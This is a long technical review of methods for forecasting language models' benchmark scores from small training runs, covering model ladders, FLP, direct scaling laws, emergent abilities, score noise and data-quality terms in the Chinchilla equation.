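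Some benchmarks are also too small or too noisy to forecast precisely. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking how much a benchmark's loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve. But this result depends heavily on Winogrande, which had by far the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the correlation is only about 0.33. A developer can use the check to spot a very noisy benchmark, but can learn little from it about the others.

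Cutting the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the smaller target's raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved forecasts more than training small ones for longer. The team also forecast scores for a 32-billion-parameter target trained on 6 trillion tokens, using the same 16 models and 0.45% of the target's compute. Errors were generally larger, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

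### The format of the question

These results apply to one way of asking multiple-choice questions. Bhagia and colleagues give the model each question without listing the options, measure the model's loss on each option, and count the option with the lowest loss as its choice. Even small models do better than chance this way.

In the other common format, the model reads all the options and replies with a letter. Small models guess at random here, because they haven't learned to connect an answer to its letter. The 7-billion-parameter target learned this suddenly, after about 70,000 of its 928,000 training steps, and at about the same point on every benchmark. The larger target learned it after about 20,000 steps. No sigmoid could fit the whole course of training.

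The team could still forecast letter-format MMLU scores within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the accuracy curve to checkpoints of the targets themselves. The method required about half of the smaller target's training run and a quarter of the larger one's. Such a forecast comes too late to help a developer decide whether to start a run, though it can inform the decision to continue.

### FLP: using pre-training loss instead

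In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) also forecast in two steps, but they use loss on general text as the intermediate measure instead of loss on benchmark answers. Their method, FLP (FLOPs, loss and performance), predicts loss from training compute, then task performance from loss. They trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the performance of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

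Their equations are simpler than the ladder's. Loss is a power law in compute alone, L = (C/C_N)^(α_N), and the task score is a linear function of loss, P = w₀ + w₁L. A straight line works because the team uses only checkpoints that score at least 5 points above chance, which leaves out the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve. The sigmoid they tried predicted less well.

Chen and colleagues argue that predicting loss from compute, and then score from loss, uses small models more efficiently than predicting score directly from compute. On most of their benchmarks, models needed more than 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to beat chance, so only three of the 12 small models could be used to fit score directly against compute. All 12 can be used to fit the loss curve, and the larger ones provide many useful checkpoints for fitting the line from loss to score.

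They tested six benchmarks, including some where the model writes out its answer, such as TriviaQA's factual questions and HumanEval. Prediction errors stayed within 5% of the score for the 7-billion-parameter model and within 10% for the larger one. For example, an error of 5% on a score of 80 is 4 points. A direct power law fitted to the same small models was less accurate for both of these models.

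The error may be larger on the 13-billion-parameter model partly because it had fewer training tokens per parameter. The small models and the 7-billion-parameter target all had about 180 tokens per parameter. The 13-billion-parameter model had the same 1.26 trillion tokens as the 7-billion-parameter target, or only about 97 per parameter. A law that uses compute alone can't account for this difference.

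General loss also becomes less useful when the data mix changes. If a developer adds code to the training data, the loss on code may fall while the loss on ordinary text rises, so the average stays the same even though the model's abilities have changed. Chen and colleagues therefore built a second version, FLP-M, which forecasts the loss separately for several kinds of text. A small neural network then learns to predict the task score from these losses. For models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with different mixes of code and general text, most forecasts came within 10% of the actual score.

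### The direct law

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a team at Apple predicted task scores without first predicting loss. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics.

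Guessing has to come out of the score before the law can apply. If Q is a model's accuracy and Q_random is the accuracy of guessing, the rescaled score is:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

On a four-option test, an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20. A model that guesses gets 0, and a perfect model still gets 1. The team estimated Q_random by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Tests with written answers need no rescaling.

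For models with 20 tokens per parameter, the law is a power law in compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the rescaled score where rescaling applies. As compute grows, −log Q falls toward zero and the score rises toward 100%. Suppose ten times more compute halves −log Q on some test. A model that scores 1% would then score 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% after successive tenfold increases. The gains are largest in the middle, so two constants are enough to produce an S-shape, whereas the ladder's accuracy curve needs four in addition to its loss equation.

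To cover other ratios of tokens to parameters, the team replaced compute with two terms modelled on the Chinchilla equation:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula has no E term because the paper assumes that a model with unlimited parameters and data would answer every question correctly. The paper also gives a version with a maximum score below 100%, since real benchmarks contain some mislabelled or ambiguous questions.

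For the main test, the team fitted the compute-only law to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out those that scored less than 5 points above chance. They then used it to forecast the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. A more flexible power law with a bend in it had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points.

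| Benchmark | What it tests | Error (points) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday scenes | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 | 9.7% |

The GSM8K error is the largest of the twelve, but it is smaller than the 13-point error of van Adrichem and colleagues, who extrapolated much further on the same test. The LBPP error is small in points but large relative to the score, because the models solved few of the problems. For a rare ability, relative error is often more informative than error in points.

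The version with separate terms for N and D had an average error of 1.8 points on its own held-out set. This set contained the runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and all those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the experiments, so the test covered both large models and small models with unusually long training.

The direct approach also works when a model gets several attempts at a programming problem. Evaluators then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The Apple team found that −log(pass@k) falls roughly as a power of k, and that it falls faster for models trained with more compute. An equation combining k and compute had an average error of 2.8 points on held-out HumanEval results.

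### One step or two

The Apple team argue that two-step forecasts are less accurate because any error in the predicted loss carries into the accuracy prediction and adds to the error in the curve relating loss to accuracy. They built two-step forecasts from their own runs, predicting the loss on the correct answer from compute and then accuracy from that loss. The average error was 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to accuracy and 4.7 with a sigmoid, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. The two-step forecasts also needed larger training runs to become reliable.

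The 1.5 is lower than the 2.0 above, apparently because the two averages cover different tests. The 1.5 matches the average error on five multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), so the comparison seems to exclude programming and mathematics. A two-step forecast is hard to set up for those tests, since a programming problem has many correct solutions and no single answer on which to measure the loss.

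Near the 7-billion-parameter target, an error of 0.01 in task loss changes the accuracy predicted by Bhagia and colleagues' curves by about 0.8 points on MMLU and about 1.4 points on HellaSwag.

However, Bhagia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tried direct forecasts and found them worse. Their results probably differ from the Apple team's because of the equations and the number of runs. Chen and colleagues' direct law was a plain power law for the score, which can't flatten out as the score approaches 100%. Bhagia and colleagues merged their two equations into one with seven constants and fitted it to only 16 finished models. The average error was above 30 points, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted score didn't depend on model size at all. The Apple team's law has only two or four constants, and they fitted it to many more runs.

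Of those runs, the ones at 20 tokens per parameter within the fitting range used more than 3 × 10²² FLOP in total, over four-fifths of the compute of the largest held-out model. The team wanted to test the law, and a developer who trusted it could train fewer models. Still, the results don't show that a direct forecast would work as well using only 1% of the held-out model's compute.

Loss is most useful when the small models use little compute and the test is hard for them. The 190-million-parameter model in the MMLU example scores less than 5 points above chance, so the direct method would exclude it, while the ladder can use its loss. Predicting loss as an intermediate step also lets researchers find which part of a forecast failed, as Bhagia and colleagues did with ARC-Challenge. Loss can also distinguish models with the same compute but different ratios of tokens to parameters, although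 a direct law with separate terms for N and D can do this too. If a developer can train many small models that score well above chance, the present evidence favours the direct law.

### Choosing a better proxy

A proxy metric stands in for the task score in a forecast. The loss on the correct answer is an imperfect proxy because, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed, accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Bhagia and colleagues therefore tried a loss that includes the wrong answers. The average error in converting loss to accuracy fell from 3.6% to 2.75%, but the complete forecast was worse on several tests. On MMLU, the error for the smaller target model rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points.

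The new loss varied too little between good and bad models. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in the predicted loss could make the accuracy forecast badly wrong. A proxy therefore has to be easy to extrapolate as well as closely related to the score.

The Apple team compared several other proxies, including the losses on different text collections and the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers. Almost all of them accounted for over 95% of the variation in accuracy between models, and the team concluded that the choice of proxy matters little. But all of the models came from one training programme, where nearly everything improves together as compute grows. The same proxies could be much worse at separating models trained on different data.

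Predicting a whole benchmark score from one part of the benchmark was less consistent. On MMLU, accuracy in sociology accounted for 99% of the variation in the overall score, while accuracy in global facts accounted for only 24%. A developer who evaluates a few subjects to save time could get very different forecasts depending on which ones they choose.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

A benchmark score is an average over questions that models learn to answer at different scales. If half the questions on a test are easy and half are very hard, scores may rise quickly to 50% as models grow, then level off until models are large enough to start solving the hard half. A single smooth curve would forecast this pattern poorly, even if progress on each half were perfectly regular.

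Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, group test items by how performance on them changes with scale, a method they call clustering on difficulty. They keep the groups that improve in a regular way as compute increases, fit a scaling law to each, and combine the results into a forecast for this predictable part of the benchmark. They then use another equation to convert that forecast into one for the whole benchmark.

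For a model with 70 billion parameters, more than any target in the ladder, FLP or direct-law experiments, the average error over eight benchmarks was only 1.55%. The method still depends on a conversion, because Xu and colleagues forecast the irregular questions only through their relation to the regular ones. If a much larger model suddenly began to solve a group of questions that all the small models had failed, the small models' results would not have helped predict when.

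### How far the forecasts reach

A forecast is easier to get right when the small runs use nearly as much compute as the target, and the gap differs greatly between these experiments. The table compares the most compute used in any single small run with the compute used to train the target.

| Forecast | Largest small run (FLOP) | Target (FLOP) | Increase | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ladder, 7B | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 83 times | 3.8 points on average |
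| Model ladder, 13B | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 200 times | 4.2 points on average |
| FLP, 7B | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 5.1 × 10²² | 5 times | Within 5% of the score |
| FLP, 13B | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 9.9 × 10²² | 10 times | Within 10% of the score |
| Direct law | Up to 6 × 10²¹ | Up to 3.8 × 10²² | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |

The direct law had a smaller error than the ladder, but it extrapolated over a much shorter distance and was tested on partly different benchmarks, so the smaller error doesn't show that it is more accurate in general. The ladder's forecasts covered only multiple-choice tests in the format that suits small models.

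In nearly all these experiments, the small and large models also shared the same architecture, data mix and training method. When the Apple team trained a second series on C4 alone, the direct law still fitted eight of the benchmarks well, with new constants. But the models scored no better than chance on programming and mathematics, because C4 contains little of either. A forecast from the original series would have been badly wrong for these models, even with the right N and D. The team didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or the effects of post-training.

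The choice of benchmarks also makes the forecasts look more accurate. Bhagia and colleagues left two noisy tests out of their main results, and studies that re-examined a wider range of tasks found that most scale irregularly. The Apple team report average errors for the direct law but no calibrated prediction intervals, which would give a range likely to contain the true score. The law missed the GSM8K score by 5.6 points in this experiment, but a developer cannot tell from this how large an error to allow for on a new test or a larger model.

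## How often task forecasts fail on re-examination

The ladder, FLP and direct-law experiments each covered six to twelve benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell.

### The 46 tasks

The data come from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), who trained models of many sizes on several collections of text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre's team claimed a clear trend only for averages over dozens of benchmarks and said that single tasks can be hard to predict. The re-examination is therefore consistent with their main result, but it shows how much the individual tasks behind the average differ.

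Lourie and colleagues plotted each task score against the loss on held-out text and fitted the equation that Gadre's team had used. Written for accuracy instead of error rate, it is:

Acc(L) = 1 − ε + k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Accuracy rises more and more steeply as the loss falls, and is linear in e^(−γL). Each of the other 28 tasks showed one of five irregular patterns. The examples in the table come from several studies, and the one for inverse scaling is only an illustration.

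| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | It falls | Ending a famous proverb with an unusual word, if better models are more likely to recite the usual ending |
| Nonmonotonic | It switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA in the models of Gadre's team |
| Noisy | It rises, but with large variation around the trend | Winogrande, the pronoun test that fluctuated most in the model ladder |
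| Trendless | It stays flat, or varies too much to show a trend | BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, in a group of models from the Allen Institute for AI |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, rises abruptly and levels off | MMLU with letter answers, which models learn to give quite suddenly |

Inverse scaling, in which larger models score worse, is the hardest pattern to forecast because a developer who extends the trend may get even the direction wrong. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that inverse scaling can become U-shaped, with scores falling and then recovering in larger models, so a decline among small models doesn't reliably predict how a large model will perform.

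The 39% is the share of tasks that Lourie and colleagues classed as predictable after judging the shape of each trend over all the available models. They did not fit a law to small models and test it on large ones, so the figure is not a success rate for actual forecasts. They also defined the patterns informally, and they accept that other researchers might classify some tasks differently. If six more tasks counted as predictable, most of the tasks would be predictable.

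### Changing the text used to measure loss

A two-step forecast needs some text on which to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, the web collection, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix. They measured each model's loss on C4 and on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The table shows which training text seemed to give the higher task score at the same loss.

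| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama | C4 |

The models and their task scores are the same in both columns, and only the loss differs. The likely explanation is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on RedPajama will then have a lower loss on code than a C4 model that is equally good at answering questions. If we compare models with equal loss on code, we match a weaker RedPajama model with a stronger C4 model, and C4 looks like the better training text.

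This matters less when a developer trains the small models and the target on the same data, because one curve from loss to score can then serve for all of them. But a developer who uses that curve to choose between two datasets could pick the wrong one. The direct law doesn't require choosing a text for measuring loss, but it needs new constants for each training mix.

### The same task in two research groups

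Lourie and colleagues also compared the results of Gadre's team with those of Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. The two groups had ten tasks and some training collections in common. To put the models on one scale, Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 Allen Institute checkpoints on C4. These checkpoints covered five sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training collections and eight stages of training.

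For example, trends on three tasks differed between the models from Gadre's team and those from the Allen Institute. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the Gadre models but followed a clean trend in the Allen Institute models. BoolQ scores showed a visible trend only in the Gadre models. MMLU scores rose in both groups, but the trends differed in shape and in amount of noise.

Some of the reasons are mundane differences in experimental setup. The Allen Institute's models covered too narrow a range of losses for the BoolQ trend to show. Gadre's team used a version of CommonsenseQA with fewer answer options, which raises the score expected from guessing. The groups also differed in architecture, question wording, the number of worked examples before each question, and whether the model replied with a letter or the answer itself. At least one version of the testing software used by Gadre's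 team had a wrong answer key for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

Irregular scaling can therefore come from the test set-up as much as from the ability being tested. Developers can correct a faulty answer key or train models over a wider range, but they have to check with their own models whether a trend published by another group holds in their system.

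### Why the Apple team found better fits

By contrast, the predictions of the Apple team's direct law for larger models were off by only 2.0 points on average across twelve benchmarks. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

The exponential curve from Gadre's team can fit a score that starts flat and then climbs, but not one that then levels off at the top. An earlier version of Lourie and colleagues' paper described the breakthrough tasks as those that an S-shaped curve fits better. The Apple team's law is S-shaped, so it could fit some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues counted as irregular.

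The Apple team also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes most of the flat, noisy part of the curve. Lourie and colleagues had no reason to exclude weak models, because they were asking whether a trend exists across the whole range. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the Apple team acknowledges that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. They found that the fits can be brittle below that amount.

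The tasks differed too. The Apple team chose twelve popular benchmarks and trained on a mix that included the code and mathematics some of them require. The 46 tasks included parts of BIG-Bench, a large collection of unusual problems, and the Apple team says such mixtures are likely to produce steps or reversals. The held-out models also had at most 6.7 times the compute of the models used in the fit, so there was little range over which a curve could change direction.

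Much of the criticism still holds. The direct law always predicts a higher score for more compute, so no choice of constants can make it fit an inverse or nonmonotonic task. If runs near chance are excluded, a developer whose small models all score near chance has nothing to fit. Neither study gives a way to tell in advance whether a new task will scale regularly. But the 39% figure can't serve as a general failure estimate, because it depends on the equation, the tasks and the range of models.

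In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues tested how much an S-shaped curve helps predict accuracy from loss. Their team includes all three researchers who wrote the 2025 study. They fitted a separate curve for each of 66 tasks and used the true loss of the models being predicted, so no error could come from forecasting the loss. The average error was still 3.56 points. On MMLU the error was 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for predicting the average score of the training models every time. On BoolQ the figures were 6.5 and 7.0. Errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar models with a different random seed.

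Hu and colleagues instead trained a small neural network on 144 past training runs, each tested on the 66 tasks, to predict how scores tend to develop. It uses the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens, because two models with the same average loss can have very different strengths. Its average error was 1.99 points, and its 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were nearly the right width. However, the network needs data from the first 20% of a model's training run, so it can't replace a forecast made before training begins.

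### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers have argued longer over the breakthrough pattern. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities", where models below a certain scale show no trend or perform near chance on a task, while larger ones succeed. If such jumps are real changes in the models, researchers may not be able to predict a large model's abilities from small ones.

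Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps can come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose a model has to write ten tokens correctly in a row to get a point, and has the same chance of getting each one right. The chance of a fully correct answer is then the tenth power of the chance for a single token.

| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
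|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |

The model improves at every step, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting none right, the same score as a model with no ability. Partial credit or a larger test would reveal the gradual improvement. OpenAI relied on a similar idea when it used the mean log pass rate to forecast GPT-4's programming performance.

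Schaeffer and colleagues summarise a different account, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in which performance on a task becomes predictable only after the pre-training loss falls below a certain threshold. Models above that loss, whatever their size, would be little help in predicting how the score will rise. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites this work and later work by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that a well-chosen metric removes only some of the irregularity.

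If the metric causes the jump, a developer can use a finer measure to get the information needed for a forecast from small models. If there is a loss threshold, the developer has to train some models beyond it before fitting a forecast. A jump that remains when the score gives partial credit is evidence for a threshold.

A jump may matter in practice even when the metric explains it. A program with one wrong line often doesn't run, so the pass rate is the right measure for its users. A forecaster still has to predict when that rate will start to rise.

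### The probability of wrong answers

The tenth-power argument applies to answers that a model writes out. Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues, including all three authors of the 2023 reply, described in their 2024 paper. The score is based on the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options:

share of correct answer = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong options)]

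Suppose the correct answer's probability is 2% and the wrong options total 3%, so the correct answer's share is 40%. A larger model doubles the correct answer's probability to 4%. Its share rises to 67% if the wrong options fall to 2%, but drops to 33% if they rise to 8%. The loss on the correct answer improves by the same amount in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the share will rise or fall.

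Schaeffer and colleagues found that the smoother metrics suggested in the earlier reply aren't enough to make progress visible on multiple-choice tests. The Brier score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but it is calculated from the rescaled shares, after the wrong options have already weakened the link to compute. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score restored only a little of that link. The ranking of metrics by the strength of this link, from the log-probability of the correct answer at the top to accuracy at the bottom, was the same in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic they checked.

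They suggest also forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, since these tend to move with the probability of the correct one. This is difficult, as Bhagia and colleagues found when a loss that included wrong answers made their MMLU forecast much worse.

These correlations are for single questions, which helps explain why whole benchmarks can still follow smooth curves. If the wrong options gain probability on some questions and lose it on others, much of the effect cancels out in an average over thousands of questions. It won't cancel out on a short test, or when larger models give more probability to the same kind of wrong answer across the questions, as they can on a task with inverse scaling.

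### Noise in the scores

Part of a forecast's error comes from noise in the model's score rather than from the scaling law. The score changes from one checkpoint to the next, even near the end of training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

"Signal and Noise" defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's score over its final checkpoints, divided by its average score. To test whether this also captures variation from other random sources, the researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the data order in ten and the random starting values in the other ten. Scores varied between these runs on mostly the same benchmarks where they varied between checkpoints. A developer can therefore estimate the noise from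 a single run.

Heineman and colleagues then used Bhagia and colleagues' ladder models to forecast the 13-billion-parameter target's scores on 30 tasks. Across tasks, the noise in the target's last 30 checkpoints correlated at 0.65 with the forecast's relative error, accounting for about 43% of the variation in error. This is better evidence of a link between noise and error than the ladder's own noise check, which depended mostly on one benchmark. But the noise was measured on the target itself, so a developer making a forecast before training would have to estimate it from smaller models. Heineman and colleagues also argue that an error smaller than the target's normal fluctuation is partly luck. MMLU, Social IQa, TriviaQA and the programming test MBPP+ all had errors of about 2% to 3% but different amounts of noise, so their forecasts don't all deserve the same confidence.

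One remedy is to replace the usual score with bits per byte, which is essentially the ladder's task loss in different units. Heineman and colleagues forecast both measures for the 13-billion-parameter target using models of up to 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Relative error, usual score | Relative error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
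| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 7.6% | 27.8% |

Bits per byte had the lower error on 73% of the benchmarks. The gains are largest in programming and mathematics, where small models solve almost nothing but still assign a measurable probability to the correct solution. The two columns show errors in forecasting different quantities, so a 1.0% error in bits per byte on MBPP isn't a 1.0% error in the share of programs that work. Converting one into the other brings back the uncertainty of the second step.

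Averaging each small model's results over its final checkpoints is a simpler remedy. It reduced the forecast error in bits per byte on 20 of the 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval.

Dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark can also help. Heineman and colleagues compared the noise with the signal, meaning the spread of scores between different models, and found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full test. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected to overlap by chance. Keeping only the 16 subjects also means that the forecast covers a narrower test.

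### Choices made in the fitting

The same training runs can give different forecasts depending on how a researcher fits them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and identified four areas where researchers make such choices: the form of the equation, the design of the training runs, the selection of checkpoints and measurements, and the method of fitting the constants. Most of the papers did not report enough detail for others to repeat the work.

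| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with fitted constants | 45 |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

The missing details can change a conclusion, as a faulty fitting program did for the original Chinchilla constants. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover data from a chart to find that fault, and a similar check would take as much work for most of the surveyed papers. Of the papers that reported how many data points they used for each law, most used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the small runs a law remains accurate.

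*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and others, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about small models. It argues that laws fitted to these models fail mainly because of poorly tuned hyperparameters, the training settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses. The team fitted loss equations to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each scale. With four combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

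Small models need thorough tuning because few settings suit them. About 8% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few will therefore tend to underrate the smallest models more than larger ones, which distorts the slope of the fitted curve. Even after such tuning, small errors grew when the team extrapolated the loss. The team measured only loss, on models of up to 268 million parameters, so it isn't known how many of the 28 irregular tasks would follow a regular trend if the small models were better tuned.

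## Experiments that vary the quality of the training data

The forecasts so far mostly assume that the small models and the large one are trained on the same kind of text. A developer can also improve the text by filtering it, removing duplicates or rewriting it, and then needs to know how many extra tokens or parameters would give the same gain. The simplest approach treats quality as a multiplier on the amount of data. This works fairly well for deliberately damaged text over a limited range, but less well for the filters that developers use.

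### A single number for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality number, Q, to the data term of the Chinchilla equation:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q lies between 0 and 1. At Q = 1 this is the ordinary Chinchilla equation. As Q falls, the data term grows, and the exponent γ sets how fast.

The paper proposes two ways to estimate Q. The first uses the corruption rate: if 10% of a dataset is corrupt, Q is 0.9. A developer can estimate this rate by inspecting a random sample. The second is for defects that are harder to count, such as poor coverage or too much repetition. The developer gives each defect a penalty, adds the penalties to get a total deficiency, Δ, and sets Q = e^(−Δ). A total of 0 gives a Q of 1, and 0.7 gives about 0.5. The developer has to choose the weight of each penalty, so two teams could give the same text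 different values of Q.

In the experiments, the team controlled the corruption rate by damaging the text themselves. They replaced half the tokens in some documents with random ones and defined Q as the share of documents they left alone, so at Q = 0.5 about a quarter of all the training tokens were wrong. They trained a small language model, with about 99 million parameters judging by its published dimensions, for one epoch on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. They tried seven values of Q from 0.5 to 1 at each data size and ran each combination three times, for 63 runs in total. In another 63 runs, they tested English-to-German translation on a 133-million-parameter model and replaced tokens with blanks instead of random tokens.

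| Task | β | γ | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 3.44 |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.07 |

Each task used only one model size, so the fit can't separate the model-size term from E, and the E in the table includes both. For the same reason, the experiments don't directly test the team's claim that better data can make up for a smaller model.

### What the fitted γ means

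Moving Q inside the power gives the effective data:

D^β × Q^γ = (D × Q^(γ/β))^β

A dataset of D tokens with quality Q therefore lowers the loss as much as D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens.

Subramanyam and colleagues compare their values of γ, 0.40 and 0.17, with theories of learning from noisy data, which suggest exponents of 1 or more. Because their values are well below 1, they conclude that effective data falls more slowly than quality, and that models are robust to moderate corruption. But in the theories' formula, D_eff = D × Q^γ, γ applies directly to the amount of data, while in the loss equation it also includes a factor of β, as the proof in the paper's appendix shows. Dividing by β makes the values comparable, and gives 1.01 for language modelling and 0.69 for translation.

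At Q = 0.5, the effective data is about 50% of the actual data for language modelling and 62% for translation. In language modelling, the damaged documents added almost nothing, even though half of their tokens were correct. Only the translation model showed the robustness that the team claims. The team suggests that blanks may do less harm than random tokens, which give the model false evidence about which words go together.

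The published results also show where the multiplier starts to fail. The table gives the average of the three language-modelling runs at each setting and compares the effect of halving Q with the effect predicted by the fitted equation.

| Training tokens | Loss at Q = 1 | Loss at Q = 0.5 | Measured increase | Increase from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
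| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

At 10 billion tokens, the damage increased the loss by about 70% more than the equation predicts. Repeated runs at that size differed in loss by less than 0.01, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that a model trained on text full of random words learns to assign probability to random words, which would keep its loss on clean text higher however much data it had. But in the equation, the loss added by low quality always shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

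The estimate of γ also depends on the learning rate. It was 0.39 to 0.40 at two sensible rates, but 0.18 at a rate that was too high and 0.04 at one that was far too low. A developer who compares datasets using badly tuned small models could therefore conclude that data quality hardly matters.

### How lower quality moves the data limit

With Q in the equation, the data limit, the point of equal returns from parameters and data, becomes:

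D = (βB / (αA))^(1/β) × N^(α/β) × Q^(−γ/β)

Only the last factor is new. The limit in effective tokens stays the same, but a developer needs more actual tokens to reach it. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the limit for a 7-billion-parameter model is 144 billion tokens. The table assumes Q = 1 for the training data used to fit those constants and uses the ratio γ/β from each of the two noise experiments.

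| Quality (Q) | Limit, language-modelling ratio | Limit, translation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 144 billion | 144 billion |
| 0.9 | 160 billion | 155 billion |
| 0.75 | 193 billion | 176 billion |
| 0.5 | 290 billion | 233 billion |

For a developer with 200 billion tokens of clean text, data would no longer be the limit, and a larger model would help more than extra text. If half the documents were as badly damaged as in the language-modelling experiment, extra text would still help more.

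The formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of cleaning the data. With the language-modelling ratio, raising Q from 0.75 to 0.9 increases the effective data by 20%. For a dataset of a trillion tokens, that is equivalent to adding 200 billion tokens of the original quality, provided the cleaning removes little text. These figures combine constants from different datasets and come from models of about 100 million parameters, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

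### What filtering and rewriting do to the equation

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of changes to the dataset and found that they affected all five constants. If quality only multiplied the amount of data, these changes would affect only B.

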